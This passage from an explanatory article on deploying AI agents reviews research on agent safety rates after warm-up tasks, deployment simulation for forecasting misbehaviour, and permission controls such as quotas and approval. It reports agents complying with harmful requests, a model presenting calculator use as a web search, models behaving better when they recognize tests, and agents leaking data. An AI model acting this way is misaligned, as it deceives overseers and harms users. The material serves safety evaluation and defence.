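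The agent completes between 0 and 20 ordinary tasks and then receives the harmful request. Another language model reads the whole session and judges whether the agent carried out the harmful action or intended to. The *safety rate* is the percentage of the 400 harmful requests for which it did neither. The team ran each test three times on seven openly available models from four families, counting Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 as separate families:

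| Model | Harmful request first | After 5 tasks | After 20 tasks | Harmful request first, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.7% | 55.1% | 57.8% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.6% | 53.2% | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.1% | 57.6% | 72.5% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.1% | 74.8% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.1% | 62.8% | 67.4% | 78.6% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 61.8% | 72.0% | 75.0% | 71.8% |
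| Gemma 4 26B | 82.9% | 90.0% | 91.8% | 89.6% |

Sun and colleagues report that safety improves by "9–52%" between 0 and 20 tasks. These figures are percentage-point differences between the first and third columns of results. The improvement is more even in relative terms, since the share of harmful requests that the agents went along with fell by about half in five of the models and by about a third in the other two. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 94.3% to 42.2%, and for the larger Gemma model from 17.1% to 8.2%.

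To find the cause, Sun and colleagues replaced parts of the earlier conversation with other text. As a baseline, they left all 20 earlier exchanges blank. Restoring only the ordinary requests raised the final safety rate by 17 points on average, while restoring only the agent's replies raised it by 8. They conclude that the requests matter most, and suggest that these requests activate an "agent persona" in the model.

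That conclusion holds on average but not for every model. When random text replaced both requests and replies, Llama-3.1-8B reached 70% and Qwen3.5-9B reached 77%, both better than after 20 real tasks. Both Qwen3 models ended slightly below their starting points. The persona explanation may be right for some models, but these results don't establish it.

An agent's safety rate can also rise because it replies in words instead of using its tools, which limits the harm it can do with them. Llama-3.1-8B learned to do this from a history in which the agent answered every task with a short agreeable sentence. Its safety rate rose to 90%, but its score on API-Bank, a test of ordinary tool use, fell from 78% to 50%.

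### Warming up an agent

Sun and colleagues propose a *warm-up* as a remedy. The agent completes five to ten ordinary tasks before users can reach it, and the whole exchange stays in the context. On SODA, models gained an average of 25 points after 20 tasks, with 19 of those points gained after five tasks and 23 after ten. On two existing safety benchmarks, 20 tasks raised the average safety rate by 23 points (AgentHarm) and 8 points (Agent Safety Bench). Average scores on two tests of ordinary tool use hardly changed.

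Adding a safety instruction takes even less work. For the last column of the table, the team added two sentences that told the agent to put user safety first and to refuse harmful requests. For six of the seven models, this worked better than 20 warm-up tasks or came within 4 points. Only Llama-3.1-8B remained far behind. Sun and colleagues note that most models still improved with further tasks, so the instruction did not close the gap between early and late requests. But the safety rate matters more to an operator than the gap, so it makes sense to add the instruction first and then test whether a warm-up helps further. With both the instruction and 20 tasks, safety rates ranged from 79% to 95%, so even the best model still complied with about one harmful request in 20.

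A longer history doesn't always make an agent safer. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, used harmless formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules. With descriptions of 20 extra tools in its context, Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at the fifth turn but only 33% at the sixteenth. It still included a required incident number in every response, so a check on that rule alone would have missed the problem. Compliance hardly declined in one model, Gemma 4 31B.

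In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded the models' context with random text, up to 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate for harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell sharply from about 80%. Both models also got worse at harmless tasks, so some of the refusals may result from that decline rather than from caution.

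Zhao, Zhang and colleagues found in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that agents that store lessons from past tasks can also become less safe in high-risk situations, even when all those tasks were harmless. They attribute this to the stored experience, which is mostly about getting tasks done. There is therefore a case only for a short warm-up, and the operator should test it on the model and session lengths that the office will use.

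### Replaying old conversations with a new model

When a developer replaces a model, it has no record of the new one but often has many conversations with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI uses these conversations to forecast misbehaviour:

1. Engineers draw a random sample of recent conversations, after software has removed identifying information.
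2. They cut each one off after a user's message, and the new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. A language model checks every reply for each known kind, and the share of replies that show it is the forecast.
5. After release, the team applies the same checks to real conversations and compares the results.

The main advantage of replayed conversations over conventional tests is realism. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled as tests 5.1% of the replayed conversations, 5.4% of the real ones and nearly all the conventional tests. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use, a kind of sim-to-real gap that a cart doesn't have.

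The team studied three successive updates to GPT-5, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after an update. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these (92%). The comparison method, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 (54%).

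Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the team analysed nine of them retrospectively. The two methods gave different answers in five cases, and the simulation was right each time. In three of those five, the comparison method had found no violations in either model, so it gave no direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the comparison method in 16.

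### How large the errors are

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of exact rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 replies, an error of that size gives a forecast of about 7 or 15. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for the behaviour of using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation software and the real service, which engineers can probably reduce. If the simulation had reproduced the service perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

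A much simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one, did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a developer can't know before release which categories those will be. The simulation is therefore more useful as a warning of change than as a source of exact rates.

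OpenAI evaluated its method on its own models, using private data and its own models as graders. However, the team publicly registered its GPT-5.4 predictions, and revised them after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. It also published corrections that made its method look worse. Other researchers can run a rougher version of the evaluation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

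The method cannot reliably detect rare behaviour. OpenAI puts the limit at about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at exactly that rate, there is a 37% chance that 200,000 replays contain no example. At the same rate, a service that sends 100 million replies a day would produce 500 examples.

### Agents, new tools and new users

Replaying an agent's work is harder because its next step depends on what its tools return. If the old agent read a file and the new one tries to delete it, the old record doesn't show what the deletion would have returned. Letting an untested model delete the real file could cause the harm the test is meant to predict.

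Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tool results. This model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only versions of network services. The team tested the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When a separate language model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it wrongly chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked the extra information, the error rate was only 11.6%. A convincing tool result can still be wrong, but in a replay of GPT-5.4's own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones.

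All of this depends on traffic from an earlier model, much as Dejavu depends on a default policy that is already running. The warehouse's first ordering agent has no predecessor. If the operator later gives it a payment tool, the old sessions will contain no payments. Engineers could replay those sessions with the new tool available to see whether the agent uses it unnecessarily, but the replays won't include the new kinds of requests staff will make once they know the agent can pay. A new group of users also changes the requests, even if the tools stay the same. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method works when a model's capabilities change suddenly. For a new job, the operator can start collecting data in shadow mode, with the agent drafting orders while staff continue to place their own.

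### Default permissions

The operator must also decide what the agent may do. The usual security principle is *least privilege*, which gives a program only the access its task requires. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains why this is hard to apply to agents. An ordinary program has a limited purpose and a developer who can list the files it needs, whereas an agent can attempt almost any task, and the user who assigns the task may know nothing about security.

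*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates the limits an operator can place on which tools the agent sees, when it may call them, which recipients or amounts it may enter, how much data comes back and how much authority it can pass to another agent. For the warehouse agent's first weeks, a cautious default would combine read-only access, small quotas and human approval for anything irreversible.

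With *read-only access*, the agent can check stock levels and draft an order but can't change or send anything. Software outside the model should enforce this. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) includes an instruction telling agents to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions, but Gamage's results suggest that an agent may stop following such an instruction as the context grows. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) treats every visible tool as authority the agent already has, and would reveal risky tools only when an authorized task needs them. Read-only access doesn't protect secrets, because an agent that can read contracts and open web addresses could leak a contract by putting its text into an address it opens, so the operator has to restrict outside connections too.

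*Quotas* limit the damage whatever the model does, as the speed limiter does for the cart. If the agent may place three orders a day of up to 100 dollars each, it can waste at most 300 dollars a day. The limit should apply to the company's whole account. A limit per session would reset with every new conversation, and 20 agents with separate quotas could waste 6,000 dollars a day. This case for quotas is based on arithmetic, not on trials.

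The evidence on *human approval* is better but discouraging. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says people who get many such requests stop paying close attention. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the commands were probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

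In a more direct test by Anthropic, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to the website Hyrax. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has since made automated review the default on most of its subscription plans. However, the company tested its own product, and the classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, so read-only access and quotas remain useful as backups.

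These results support asking people for approval less often. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to read a plan more carefully than a single command. If the warehouse agent makes 200 tool calls a day and only four are irreversible, the operator should require approval for those four. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that each approval request describe the action's effect, such as an email's recipients and attachment, rather than just asking whether to continue.

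The tests for a machine's default action apply here too, including whether the operator can undo it. Refusing a tool call is usually harmless, but it can leave a task half finished, such as when the agent has cancelled one order and not yet placed its replacement. The operator can avoid this by combining the two steps into one action with one approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends counting false denials and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that some developers respond to frequent permission requests by turning off Claude Code's permission checks altogether, like the pilots who would have switched off an overcautious ground-collision system.
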